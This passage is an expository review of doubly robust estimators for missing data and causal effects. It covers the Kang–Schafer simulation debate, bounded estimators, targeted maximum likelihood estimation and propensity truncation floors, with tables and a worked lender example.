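| Estimator | Wrong model | RMSE, n = 200 | RMSE, n = 1,000 | Median error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
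| Normalised IPW | none | 3.86 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| Normalised IPW | propensity | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Regression | outcome | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| AIPW | none | 2.48 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| AIPW | outcome | 3.28 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| AIPW | propensity | 2.48 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| AIPW | both | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Weighted regression | both | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Regression with propensity classes | both | 3.51 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

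AIPW behaves as the theory predicts when at least one model is right. When both are wrong, its RMSE at n = 1,000 is about 90 times that of plain regression with the same wrong outcome model, and even its median error is more than four times as large. The unadjusted average of the observed outcomes is off by about 10, so in the larger samples both AIPW and normalised IPW have a higher RMSE than making no adjustment.

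The last two rows show two more doubly robust estimators, though the second is only approximately so. The first, weighted regression, fits the outcome model with weights of 1/π̂(X) and averages its predictions. The second sorts units into five classes by fitted propensity and adds the classes to the outcome model as covariates. Both avoid the very large errors, but neither does better than plain regression. Adding 1/π̂(X) itself as a covariate, which Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins had proposed in 1999, led to an RMSE of about 230,000.

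Kang and Schafer also found that replacing the logistic curve in the propensity model with the robit, a curve less sensitive to outliers, cut IPW's bias and RMSE almost in half at n = 1,000.

They explained why Bang and Robins had seen nothing like this in their own simulations. In the first simulation, the fitted propensities in large samples all lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so no weight exceeded 4. The wrong outcome model also had almost no predictive power, which made plain regression look as bad as possible.

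### Why more data made it worse

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Performance of Double-Robust Estimators When "Inverse Probability" Weights Are Highly Variable*, repeated the simulation and found two samples at n = 1,000 that distorted the results. One contained an observed unit whose correct weight was 38.7 but whose fitted weight was 17,068, so r was about 440. That weight, divided by the sample size, multiplied the unit's prediction error by about 17, and the AIPW estimate was −2,213, while the true mean was 210. Removing the two samples reduced the variance of AIPW from 6,854 to 890.

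An RMSE that depends on two samples in a thousand could change greatly with another thousand samples. Using the same simulation design, Kang and Schafer obtained an RMSE of 157 for AIPW; Robins, Sued and colleagues obtained about 84; and Tan obtained 308. The median errors agree much better, with Kang and Schafer reporting 5.32 and Tan 5.56. Kang and Schafer's RMSE of 157 is therefore best read as a sign that extreme errors occur.

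The simulation's design explains why a larger sample does not help. The fitted propensity falls as x₁ = exp(z₁/2) rises, and the logistic formula turns this into a weight that grows like exp(c·exp(z₁/2)) for some positive c. Large values of z₁ become rarer at the rate exp(−z₁²/2), which is too slow to offset this growth. The population average of r(X) is therefore infinite, so the bias formulas give no finite value for the estimates to approach, and a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous weight.

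The same growth made the estimator that used 1/π̂(X) as a covariate perform very badly. Robins, Sued and colleagues found that in a typical sample, the largest value of 1/π̂(X) was about 80 among observed units and 1,800 among unobserved ones, so the outcome model had to extrapolate to values more than twenty times the largest it was fitted on.

### Keeping the estimate within the possible range

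Robins, Sued and colleagues ran two versions of the simulation. The first followed Kang and Schafer, and the second reversed the selection, so that the analyst saw exactly the outcomes hidden in the first. The table gives mean squared errors at n = 1,000 with both models wrong.

| Estimator | Original selection | Reversed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 41,452 | 6.4 |
| Hájek | 132 | 15.8 |
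| AIPW | 7,047 | 11.5 |
| AIPW, normalised correction | 193 | 11.3 |
| Adjusted propensities | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Weighted regression | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Regression | 2.9 | 26.6 |

Under the original selection, dividing by the sum of the weights reduced the mean squared error of IPW by a factor of about 300 and that of AIPW by a factor of more than 30. Robins, Sued and colleagues attribute the gain to boundedness, meaning that the estimate cannot leave the range of values the mean could take. The Hájek estimator is bounded, unlike the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. One of their samples of 1,000 included an observed unit with a fitted propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been yes or no, and yes for that unit, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the share of yeses would have been more than 17.

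Even if the analyst knows every propensity, no exactly unbiased estimator for a yes-or-no outcome can guarantee an answer between 0 and 1. Robins, Sued and colleagues doubted that any scientist would publish a share below 0 or above 1 because the method was unbiased over hypothetical repetitions of the study. They concluded that boundedness "trumps unbiasedness" when the weights are highly variable. Hájek had made much the same choice in his reply to Basu.

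Even with a normalised correction, the AIPW estimate can fall outside the outcome's possible range. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average prediction is at most 1 and the normalised average error can add nearly 1 more, so the estimate can approach 2. Robins, Sued and colleagues described two ways to achieve boundedness while keeping double robustness.

One approach is to adjust the fitted propensities until the weighted average of the predictions among observed units equals their plain average over all units. The predictions then cancel out of the normalised formula, leaving a Hájek estimate with the adjusted weights. The other approach is to adjust the outcome model until the weighted errors of the observed units sum to zero, which weighted regression with an intercept does automatically. The correction term then disappears and the estimate is an average of predictions, which a logistic outcome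 model keeps between 0 and 1. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, also adjusts the outcome model.

Neither construction is always better. An average of predictions is inaccurate when the model extrapolates badly to unobserved units unlike any observed one. A weighted average does poorly when a few observed units have both large weights and outcomes far from their predicted values. In the original simulation, both gave mean squared errors between 11 and 15, far below 7,047 but well above the 2.9 of plain regression.

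### Whether the example favoured regression

Robins, Sued and colleagues attributed the success of regression to "unusual luck" or "cherry-picking". They pointed out that Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that doubly robust estimates can be highly variable when the weights vary widely, and that predictions from an outcome model may then be preferable. They said that Bang and Robins did not have such cases in mind when recommending routine use of doubly robust estimators.

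The reversed simulation supports part of this complaint. The population and the distorted covariates are the same, but regression now has the largest error in the table, with a bias of about 5 against about 3 for the doubly robust estimators. Extreme weights are no longer the main problem, because the rarely observed units now have low values of z₁, where exp(z₁/2) levels off. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has the smallest error, although it uses a wrong propensity model. Normalising raises its bias from 0.4 to 3.7, a sign that its scale error happened to offset its covariance error, as in the lender's example with fitted propensities of 0.5 and 0.25.

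Tan found another reversal by accident while replicating the study. Replacing z₂ with z₃ in the formula for x₄ produces an outcome model that looks even better than the original. It explains 97% of the variance among observed units, and its fitted values have a correlation of 0.99 with the correct ones. Yet the RMSE of regression at n = 1,000 rises from 1.75 to 2.67. The RMSE is 1.55 for weighted regression and 1.46 for a doubly robust estimator that Tan developed, which multiplies the augmentation term by a coefficient estimated from the data. Standard AIPW again fails, with an RMSE of 441. Tan agreed that two wrong models are not necessarily better than one, but added that they are not necessarily worse.

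In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied having picked an example to favor regression. They had first decided how well the x's should predict the outcome, how the fitted propensities should be distributed, and how wrong each model should be, then searched by trial and error for formulas that met those requirements. They had expected to show the benefits of using two models. They also noted that Bang and Robins had not cited the earlier warning, and that readers can respond only to what authors write.

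In their explanation, the linear model was inaccurate, but its errors nearly cancelled among the unobserved units. It predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, leaving an average error of only 1.68. Since half the units were unobserved, regression had a bias of half that, 0.84. The errors followed a similar pattern among observed and unobserved units, so a propensity model had little to correct. Under the reversed selection, the linear model predicted too high for the unobserved units across the whole range, so the errors did not cancel.

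An analyst can detect the second problem from the observed data by plotting the prediction errors against the fitted propensities. When Kang and Schafer saw a clear curve in that plot, they added a flexible function of the fitted propensity to the outcome model. In the reversed simulation, this reduced the mean squared error of regression from 26.6 to 7.7, lower than any doubly robust estimator had achieved in the results Robins, Sued and colleagues reported for that simulation. The same change reduced the RMSE in Tan's example to 1.27. Kang and Schafer accepted that propensities are valuable, and even necessary when many outcomes are missing, but they were not convinced that the propensities must enter the estimate as inverse weights.

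Robins, Sued and colleagues concluded that regression is itself doubly robust, meaning that it is right if either the outcome or the inverse propensity is linear in the covariates. Least squares makes the prediction errors of the observed units add up to zero when multiplied by any linear function of the covariates. If 1/π(X) is such a function, the weighted errors also add up to zero, and the regression estimate is identical to AIPW with the correct propensities. For a lender with only two types, any pair of inverse propensities is a linear function of type, so a regression of errors on type gives 0.20 with no propensity model. With continuous covariates, it is much less natural to assume that 1/π(X) is linear, since a linear formula can imply propensities outside the range from 0 to 1.

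### Better propensities or less reliance on them

In a *Comment* on the simulation, Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007) blamed the logistic regression. As statisticians at the RAND Corporation, they used propensity weights routinely and had not seen such extreme ones. They instead estimated the propensities by boosting, which adds up many small step functions of the covariates. The fitted curve flattens at the edges of the data, whereas a logistic curve continues towards 0 or 1. They chose the number of steps that gave the best covariate balance, a criterion that later researchers built into the propensity model.

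With the distorted covariates, AIPW had 51.3 times the RMSE of regression when logistic regression estimated the propensities, and 0.9 times when boosting did. Ridgeway and McCaffrey then added a term 20z₁z₂ to the outcome, which the linear outcome model missed. AIPW's ratio was then 139 with logistic propensities and 0.6 with boosted ones. They concluded that doubly robust estimation "should not be dismissed too quickly". Boosting helped less when weighting was used alone. With boosted propensities and the original outcome, normalised IPW still had 1.9 times the RMSE of regression.

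Kang and Schafer objected that this comparison gave the analyst a flexible propensity model and a rigid outcome model. The product x₁x₂ was a strong predictor in every sample they examined, and adding it to the regression nearly removed the bias. Ridgeway and McCaffrey had anticipated this reply, arguing that an analyst who tries many outcome models sees how each one changes the estimated effect and may be tempted to keep the one with the most striking result. Propensity models can be refined before anyone looks at the outcomes.

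Tan gave another reason to work on the propensity model. An analyst can check an outcome model only where outcomes are observed, so its failures are hardest to find where π(X) is close to zero, which is where regression relies on the model most. The propensity model uses every unit, whether or not its outcome is observed, so the analyst can check it across the whole sample. But a small error in a tiny propensity can multiply a weight by ten, while an error in the outcome model enters the estimate on its original scale.

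Tsiatis and Davidian proposed dividing the work according to the size of the propensity. Their hybrid estimator uses the prediction alone for units whose fitted propensity is below some small threshold and AIPW for the rest. They also noted that regression and AIPW belong to a single family. In the formula

(1/n) Σ [TY/p(X) + (1 − T/p(X)) m̂(X)],

setting p(X) to the fitted propensity gives AIPW. Setting it to 1 keeps every observed outcome and fills in the missing ones with predictions, and letting it grow without limit gives the regression estimate. Values in between might be more robust than any of these, and Tsiatis and Davidian suggested shrinking the fitted propensities towards a common value. Kang and Schafer liked the hybrid but thought a gradual transition might work better than a sharp threshold.

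Robins, Sued and colleagues doubted that any single estimate is adequate when the weights vary so much. They suggested fitting several propensity models and several outcome models and computing a doubly robust estimate for every pair. If a propensity model is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree, apart from chance, whichever outcome model they are paired with. The same holds for a correct outcome model. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a wrong model may be impossible to detect from the data when the weights are highly variable.

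The rejoinder called the search for a foolproof method "quixotic and futile". The simulation has nevertheless become a standard test for new estimators, including TMLE and methods that balance the covariates.

### The bias when every model is wrong

A simulation cannot show how often two wrong models do better than one, so Waernbaum and Pazzagli studied the question using large-sample bias formulas. The published version is *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting estimators* (2022). In it, they justify dropping the usual assumption that one model is true by observing that researchers in many studies use the models to adjust for confounding and do not expect them to describe how the data arose.

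For a single mean, let a = E[(r(X) − 1)m(X)], the bias of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and let b = E[(r(X) − 1)m̂(X)], the same quantity calculated from the predictions. The AIPW bias is a − b, so AIPW has the smaller bias exactly when b has the same sign as a and is less than twice as large. This condition is lenient, and it holds for the lender with propensities of 0.8 and 0.1 and predictions of 0.10 and 0.20. There a is 0.15 and b is 0.10, so AIPW cuts the bias from 0.15 to 0.05.

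The Hájek estimator is harder to beat because normalising has already removed the error of scale. The difference a − b must now be smaller in size than Cov(r, m)/E[r], so a weaker covariance requires more accurate predictions. The lender's predictions are not accurate enough, since the Hájek bias is only 0.033.

Waernbaum and Pazzagli work through an example with one covariate and a true treatment effect of 5.94, in which all the fitted models have curves of the wrong shape. The bias is −0.16 for Horvitz–Thompson, 0.05 for Hájek and −0.02 for AIPW. In all three of their simulated designs, AIPW has the smallest bias for each potential-outcome mean. In one design, however, Hájek has the smallest bias for the treatment effect, because its errors in the two means partly cancel in the subtraction.

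The two models can also be wrong in related ways, because the same analyst usually builds both from the same covariates. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (2026) examines a case in which the true propensity and outcome both depend on X and X², with X standard normal, but both fitted models leave out the square. Each model's error is a multiple of X² − 1. The product of the errors contains (X² − 1)², which is never negative, so the errors cannot cancel as they did for regression in the Kang–Schafer simulation. If the propensity has no linear term, the fitted propensity is 0.5 for everyone, and the AIPW bias for one mean is 4 times the product of the two omitted coefficients. The Horvitz–Thompson bias is the same, because the outcome model leaves out the only part of the outcome that contributes to the bias.

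Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call the failure "double fragility" and propose limiting it by restricting the correction so that the final estimate always lies between the regression estimate and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the worst samples of the Kang–Schafer simulation, where AIPW falls far below both, the restricted estimate equals the regression estimate. The lender's estimate does not change, because 0.25 already lies between 0.15 and 0.35. The restricted estimate cannot be further from the truth than the worse of the two estimates, but it can be further than the better one, and we cannot tell from the data which one is better.

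Waernbaum and Pazzagli's results require both the true and fitted propensities to stay above a fixed positive number. The logistic model in the Kang–Schafer simulation violates this requirement because its fitted propensities approach zero much faster than the true ones.

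## Bounded and targeted estimators, 2006–2026

The extreme errors in Kang and Schafer's simulation occurred because some fitted propensities were close to zero and the AIPW formula did not limit how far one large weight could move the estimate. Between 2006 and 2010, statisticians developed several doubly robust estimators that keep the estimate within the range of possible values. Some constrain the weights, while targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) uses the weights to adjust the outcome model and then averages the model's predictions. However, when both models are wrong, the accuracy of these estimators varies a great deal from one simulation to another.

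### Constraining the weights

Cao, Tsiatis and Davidian (2009), in *Improving efficiency and robustness of the doubly robust estimator*, proposed an "enhanced" propensity model,

π̂(X) = 1 − exp(δ + γ·X) / (1 + exp(γ·X)),

where γ·X is a linear function of the covariates, including a constant. With δ = 0 this is ordinary logistic regression. The extra parameter makes it possible to fit the model under the condition that the weights of the observed units add up to n. If δ is negative, the fitted propensity can't fall below 1 − exp(δ), so a δ of −0.05 gives a floor of about 0.049. Cao and colleagues also chose the coefficients of the outcome model to minimise the variance of the final estimate, where ordinary regression would minimise the prediction errors.

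If positive weights must add up to n, none can exceed n. This rules out the weight of 17,068 that distorted one of the Kang–Schafer samples of 1,000. The condition would also stop the lender from using fitted propensities of 0.8 and 0.1. It would still allow 0.6 and 0.3, which are wrong but happen to produce weights with the right sum.

In *Bounded, Efficient, and Doubly Robust Estimation with Inverse Weighting*, Tan (2008) added a correction with a few free coefficients to the fitted propensities, and chose the coefficients to satisfy two conditions. The weights must average 1 over the sample, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes, as in the Hájek estimator. The weighted average of the predictions among observed units must also equal their unweighted average over the whole sample. This second condition, which Robins, Sued and colleagues had also used, makes the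 estimator doubly robust.

For the lender, the two conditions determine both weights. With predictions of 0.10 and 0.20, only weights of 1.25 for type A and 5 for type B satisfy the conditions, so the estimate is 0.20 however wrong the original propensities were. This case is easy because there are as many conditions as types of applicant. With continuous covariates and only two conditions, the weights still depend mostly on the original propensity model.

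If the propensity model is right, Tan's estimator is also at least as precise in large samples as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the Hájek estimator and AIPW with the same predictions. It can be hard to compute directly because the two conditions may have no solution or several, so Tan replaced the direct calculation with two steps that are easier to solve. The adjusted propensities must be positive for observed units, but they can exceed 1, so they may not be valid probabilities.

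### Targeted maximum likelihood step by step

TMLE leaves the propensities alone and changes the predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, it has four steps:

1. Fit an outcome model m̂(X) to the observed units, by any method.
2. Fit a propensity model and calculate 1/π̂(X) for every unit, observed or not. In this literature, 1/π̂(X) is the "clever covariate".
3. Adjust the predictions with a logistic regression that has one free coefficient, ε. On the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the adjusted prediction m*(X) satisfies

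   logit m*(X) = logit m̂(X) + ε/π̂(X).

   The observed outcomes determine ε by maximum likelihood.
4. Average m*(X) over all n units.

The third step is called the fluctuation, or targeting. The covariate is clever because of the equation that maximum likelihood solves when it chooses ε:

Σ [T/π̂(X)] (Y − m*(X)) = 0.

The left side is the AIPW correction, apart from the division by n. TMLE is therefore AIPW with predictions for which the correction is zero. It is also doubly robust, and its large-sample bias has the same formula, with m*(X) in place of m̂(X). For a treatment effect, the analyst targets the two potential-outcome means separately, using 1/(1 − π̂(X)) for the untreated.

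An alternative, loss-weighted version of the third step adds the same constant ε to every unit's log-odds and uses 1/π̂(X) as a weight in the regression that determines ε. It solves the same equation but gives different predictions.

The lender can try both versions with two wrong models. As before, the predictions are 0.10 and 0.20, the fitted propensities are 0.8 and 0.1, and there are 40 errors among 400 approved applicants of type A and 30 among 100 of type B. The equation becomes

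500 m*(A) + 1,000 m*(B) = 350.

The clever-covariate version solves it with ε ≈ 0.052, which adds 0.07 to the log-odds for type A and 0.52 for type B. The loss-weighted version adds 0.43 to both.

| | Type A | Type B | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial predictions | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| TMLE, clever covariate | 0.106 | 0.297 | 0.202 |
| TMLE, loss-weighted | 0.146 | 0.277 | 0.211 |
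| True rates | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

AIPW gave 0.25 with the same inputs, and 0.217 with a normalised correction. TMLE uses the weights only to adjust the predictions, and then applies the adjusted predictions to the 500 type B applicants actually on file.

One example cannot show which method is better. The clever covariate concentrates the change on units with small fitted propensities, and in this example the type with the small propensity also had the bad prediction. Suppose instead that the old audit was right about type B, at 0.30, but put type A at 0.05. The clever-covariate version then gives 0.188, the loss-weighted version 0.189 and AIPW exactly 0.20. AIPW is right because each type has at least one correct model. TMLE does not have this protection here because its single coefficient also changes the prediction for type B, which was already correct.

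### Why the fluctuation should be logistic

A linear fluctuation would add ε/π̂(X) to the prediction itself:

m*(X) = m̂(X) + ε/π̂(X).

For the lender's original example, the linear version gives 0.203, about the same as the logistic version. If we add an applicant whom the lender refused, with a predicted error rate of 0.20 and a fitted propensity of 1 in 10,000, the coefficient ε stays at about 0.0094 because this applicant has no observed outcome. With that coefficient, the linear version predicts an error rate of over 9,000% for this applicant, which raises the estimate from 0.203 to 0.297. The logistic version adds a large number to the applicant's log-odds, which moves the prediction close to 1 but not past it, and the estimate rises by less than 0.001.

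The same method works for continuous outcomes between known limits a and b. The analyst rescales the outcome to (Y − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1, runs the logistic fluctuation on these fractions, and converts the result back to the original scale. If the limits are unknown, the analyst has to choose them, and the observed outcomes may not include the true extremes. Porter, Gruber and colleagues (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, used 0.9 times the smallest observed outcome and 1.1 times the largest.

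They also identified an estimator from the Kang–Schafer debate, the regression with 1/π̂(X) as an extra covariate, as a TMLE with a linear fluctuation. Its RMSE was about 230,000. Linear fluctuations are still used. *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* describes them as often simpler for outcomes without natural limits, such as biomarker levels, but notes that rescaling makes a logistic fluctuation possible.

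A logistic fluctuation keeps a TMLE within the outcome's range but does not make it stable. Porter and colleagues argue that no single observation can affect the estimate by more than 1/n, but on the rescaled outcome that bound applies only to the contribution of a unit's own prediction to the final average. An observed unit with a very large clever covariate also helps determine ε, which changes every unit's prediction.

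### Choosing covariates for the sake of the outcome

Analysts often choose the covariates in a propensity model by how well they predict selection, but this can add large weights for no benefit. Suppose the lender has two branches, each with 250 of the type B applicants. One approves 38% of them and the other 2%, while the audited model is wrong for 30% at both. Including the branch improves the propensity model, but it also gives a weight of 50 to five of the 100 approved type B applicants and raises an efficient estimator's standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.053. Leaving the branch out causes no bias, because the branch is unrelated to the outcome within each type.

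Collaborative TMLE, which van der Laan and Gruber introduced in 2009, is designed to leave out such covariates automatically. It builds a sequence of propensity models, each with more terms than the last, and runs the targeting step with each. The method adds terms so that the adjusted predictions fit the observed outcomes increasingly well. It then uses cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held out from the fitting, to choose where to stop. *A nonparametric super-efficient estimator of the average treatment effect* (2019) describes the method as selecting a propensity estimate by how well it "tunes" the outcome model. Some versions choose a truncation level in the same way.

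The theory behind the method is called collaborative double robustness. The propensity model needs to account only for the covariates that are still related to the outcome model's errors. If the lender's predictions were already right for both types, the propensity model would need no covariates.

Ridgeway and McCaffrey had argued that propensity models have an advantage because an analyst can refine them before seeing any outcomes. The collaborative procedure gives up that advantage. Porter and colleagues reply that an analyst can specify the whole procedure in advance, which prevents the analyst from picking the most striking result.

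Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Highly Adaptive Lasso Implied Working Models*, build a similar idea into the clever covariate. Their outcome model combines many simple step functions of the covariates and keeps only the useful ones. One of their two methods approximates the clever covariate with the functions that the outcome model kept, using a penalty to prevent large coefficients. A covariate that affects selection but not the outcome therefore tends to drop out of the targeting step.

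### The Kang–Schafer simulation again

Porter and colleagues tested these estimators on 250 samples of 1,000 units from the Kang–Schafer design. They ran each estimator both without truncation and with a floor of 0.025 on the fitted propensities. They also made the design harder by roughly doubling the effects of the hidden variables z₁ to z₄ on both the outcome and the selection. This left the population mean at 210 but lowered the mean among observed units from 200 to 184.4. The table gives mean squared errors.

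| Estimator | Original, both models wrong, no floor | Original, both wrong, floor | Harder, only outcome model wrong, floor | Harder, both wrong, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Weighted regression | 11.3 | 10.6 | 62 | 1,200 |
| AIPW | 310 | 29.6 | 77 | 1,200 |
| 1/π̂(X) as a covariate | 50,000 | 8.9 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.8 | 610 | 1,300 |
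| Tan, weighted regression | 5.3 | 5.3 | 36 | 1,200 |
| Tan, minimum-variance regression | 4.3 | 4.3 | 120 | 1,300 |
| TMLE | 24.8 | 20.0 | 23 | 1,100 |
| Collaborative TMLE | 5.0 | 4.2 | 14 | 1,200 |

In the original design, with both models wrong and no floor, TMLE reduces the mean squared error of AIPW from about 310 to 24.8. Most of the remaining error is bias, since the average estimate is 4.6 too low. Weighted regression, which Kang and Schafer had already tried, does better than TMLE, and collaborative TMLE and Tan's estimator do better still. None of them beats plain regression. The estimator of Cao and colleagues matches plain regression's bias and variance to two decimal places, which suggests that the estimator's correction was close to zero. Porter and colleagues used ordinary least squares for its outcome model, so they tested the enhanced propensity model without the variance-minimising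 coefficients.

The floor reduces AIPW's error from about 310 to 29.6. For example, the unit with a fitted weight of 17,068 had a correct weight of 38.7, and a floor of 0.025 would have given it a weight of 40. A floor can therefore correct the propensity model where it is most wrong, but it does not correct errors at moderate propensities, and AIPW's error is still about ten times that of regression.

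The harder design changes the ranking. Regression is now off by about 36, so accuracy depends on the propensity model. When that model is right and has a floor, collaborative TMLE has the smallest error, followed by TMLE. In the original design without a floor, Tan's minimum-variance version was the best of the new estimators apart from Cao's, which tied with regression. Here, Tan's has a larger error than AIPW. Adding the floor cuts TMLE's error from 89 to 23 but raises the error of Cao and colleagues' estimator from 83 to 610.

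When both models are wrong in the harder design, every method fails by about the same amount, because the distorted covariates contain z₁ only through its square. The sign of z₁ strongly affects both selection and outcome, but an analyst who has only these covariates cannot determine it. The analyst therefore faces unmeasured confounding, which was absent from the original design and which no choice among these estimators can remove.

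In another variant, z₄, like the lender's branches, affects selection but not the outcome. With the correct propensity model and the floor, collaborative TMLE had an error of 10.3, compared with 19.3 for ordinary TMLE and 67.9 for AIPW. This setting could favor a method that drops weak covariates, so Porter and colleagues also gave z₄ small effects on the outcome, between about 0.3 and 1.6 per unit. The error of collaborative TMLE stayed below 12. They say it is still an open question how the method behaves in general when a covariate matters only slightly.

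Finally, they replaced both wrong models in the original design with a super learner, which combines the predictions of several algorithms using weights chosen by cross-validation. TMLE's error fell from 20.0 to 2.1 and collaborative TMLE's from 4.2 to 2.6, both below regression's 2.8. The regression still used the rigid linear model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting.

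Porter's co-authors include Mark van der Laan, who introduced TMLE. Porter's team took the original design from critics of doubly robust estimation but devised the harder variants themselves. They also called for a large comparison not tailored to any one setting.

### How high to set the floor

Xu, Gruber and van der Laan (2026), in *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, compared the two ways of targeting at different floors on the propensity. They simulated data with four covariates, drawing 500 data sets for each combination of three sample sizes, three degrees of overlap and three degrees of error in the outcome model. The propensity model was always a correctly specified logistic regression, so the results show how to handle small propensities that the model estimates well, but provide little evidence about propensities that it gets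 wrong.

Their floor depends on the sample size:

c / (√n × ln n).

The paper prints the formula in two ways, with the logarithm outside the square root, as here, and inside it. For n = 1,000 and c = 5, the first version gives 0.023 and the second 0.060. The paper's worked values match the first. The confusion has spread to applied work. *The effect of treating hearing loss with hearing aids on plasma biomarkers* gives the truncation point for its propensity scores as √(n × ln n)/5, which is above 1 for any sample of more than ten people and so makes sense only as a cap on the weights. At n = 1,000 that cap would be 16.6, whereas the first version of the formula allows weights up to 43.7. Studies can avoid this problem by reporting the numerical value of the floor.

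The table shows the setting that Xu and colleagues present in most detail, with 1,000 units, very poor overlap and a badly wrong outcome model. The true effect is 1.75. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain it.

| c | Floor | Clever covariate: mean squared error | Coverage | Loss-weighted: mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 2.90 | 63% | 0.76 | 30% |
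| 3 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 87% | 0.92 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.15 | 95% | 1.05 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 94% | 1.10 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 92% | 1.15 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.18 | 61% | 1.26 | 0% |

The loss-weighted version is better at the lowest floor, but its bias is never below 0.8. Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to shifting all predictions together, even though the outcome model's errors are concentrated among units with small propensities. The clever covariate can make large changes for those units alone, but it needs a high enough floor to keep the changes stable, and beyond c = 7 the floor itself causes increasing bias. When overlap is good, the two versions perform almost identically.

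A floor also makes the choice between logistic and linear fluctuations matter less. In another of their comparisons with poor overlap, at c = 1, the clever-covariate version had an error of 1.3 with a logistic fluctuation and 6.3 with a linear one. At c = 5 the errors were 0.10 and 0.12, and at c = 8 the linear version was slightly better.

Xu and colleagues recommend c = 5 or 6 as a default, but their results suggest that the formula lowers the floor too quickly as samples grow. Averaged over all nine settings, the error with c = 5 was 0.056 for 500 units, 0.047 for 1,000 and 0.061 for 2,000. The best values of c for these sample sizes were 5, 7 and 10 (the largest they tried), which correspond to floors of 0.036, 0.032 and 0.029. In these simulations, a constant floor of about 0.03 would have been close to the best at every size.

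They also propose a way to choose c from the data, based on the statistician Oleg Lepski's method. The analyst starts with the largest c and tries smaller values in turn. At each step, if the estimate falls, the upper end of its confidence interval must not rise, and if the estimate rises, the lower end must not fall. The estimate must therefore move at least as far as the interval widens on that side. The analyst stops at the first step that fails.

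Used alone, the rule can continue to very small values of c, where the usual variance formula is unreliable. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude any c whose estimate is too far from the most truncated estimate. The permitted distance is a multiple of the most truncated estimate's standard error, and the multiple grows slowly with the sample size. This restriction works only if the most truncated estimate is a reasonable starting point, and in the table's setting that estimate is biased by 0.36.

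With variances from a bootstrap that repeats only the targeting step, the procedure had average errors of 0.061, 0.043 and 0.043 at the three sample sizes. A fixed c of 6 gave slightly lower errors of 0.056, 0.036 and 0.040. The procedure is mainly useful for avoiding a floor that is far too low.

The coverage figures in the table are for intervals based on the actual spread of the estimates over the 500 data sets, which an analyst with one data set doesn't know and must estimate. At c = 6, the true variance of the clever-covariate version was 0.106, but the usual formula gave 0.013, so intervals based on it would be about a third as wide as they should be. The bootstrap gave 0.157, which would make the intervals conservative, or wider than necessary.

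### When staying in range does not help

Advocates of TMLE often argue that it should do better than AIPW in small samples because its estimates stay within the outcome's possible range. *Non-Plug-In Estimators Could Outperform Plug-In Estimators* (Qiu, 2024) gives a counterexample. Plug-in estimators, such as TMLE, average the predictions of an outcome model, while non-plug-in estimators, such as AIPW, add a correction to that average.

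Overlap is good in Qiu's simulation, with true propensities between 0.15 and 0.25, but the outcome is rare, occurring in about 1% of untreated patients and no treated ones. The target is the rate the treated patients would have had without treatment, also about 1%. A sample of 300 has about 240 untreated patients, of whom two or three typically have the outcome.

Across 200 such samples, the non-plug-in estimator gave a negative rate 10.5% of the time. But it had less bias than TMLE with the clever covariate, underestimating the rate by an average of 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for TMLE. Its confidence intervals covered the truth 83% of the time, compared with 67.5% for TMLE. Raising its negative estimates to zero reduced its bias to 0.03 points. TMLE still had a slightly smaller mean squared error, because its estimates varied less. With 2,000 patients, all the methods performed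 about equally well.

The loss-weighted version of TMLE did best in the small samples, with almost no bias and about half the mean squared error of the others, but it was the version that failed in Xu's simulations with poor overlap. The choice between the two kinds of targeting thus seems to depend on whether small propensities or rare outcomes are the main problem.

The poor results came from the targeting step. Qiu split each sample in two, fitted the models on one half and ran the fluctuation on the other. Nearly a third of the halves would contain no cases, and a logistic regression without cases pushes every prediction towards zero. Qiu suggests checking the size of ε and comparing the predictions before and after targeting. An ε above 10 or below −10 is a warning sign, though Qiu calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. The threshold should not be used to discard results. When Qiu removed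 the flagged samples, the bias of every estimator grew because the remaining samples were those with more cases.

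## Truncating weights and changing the target population, 2008–2026

TMLE and the other bounded estimators limit how much a large weight can distort an estimate. Many analysts use a simpler method: they cap large weights or drop the units that have them, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it. Others change the target population to one in which extreme weights do not arise.

### Capping a weight or dropping the unit

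Truncation keeps a unit in the sample but caps its weight, which is the same as putting a floor under its fitted propensity. Trimming removes the unit. Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights*, use the words this way, though other authors use them interchangeably.

Suppose the lender approves type B applicants with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, and still approves type A with probability 0.8. It approves about ten of 500 type B applicants, and each has a weight of 50. The true error rate is still 0.20. The table gives large-sample approximations for the Hájek estimate as the lender lowers the weight for type B.

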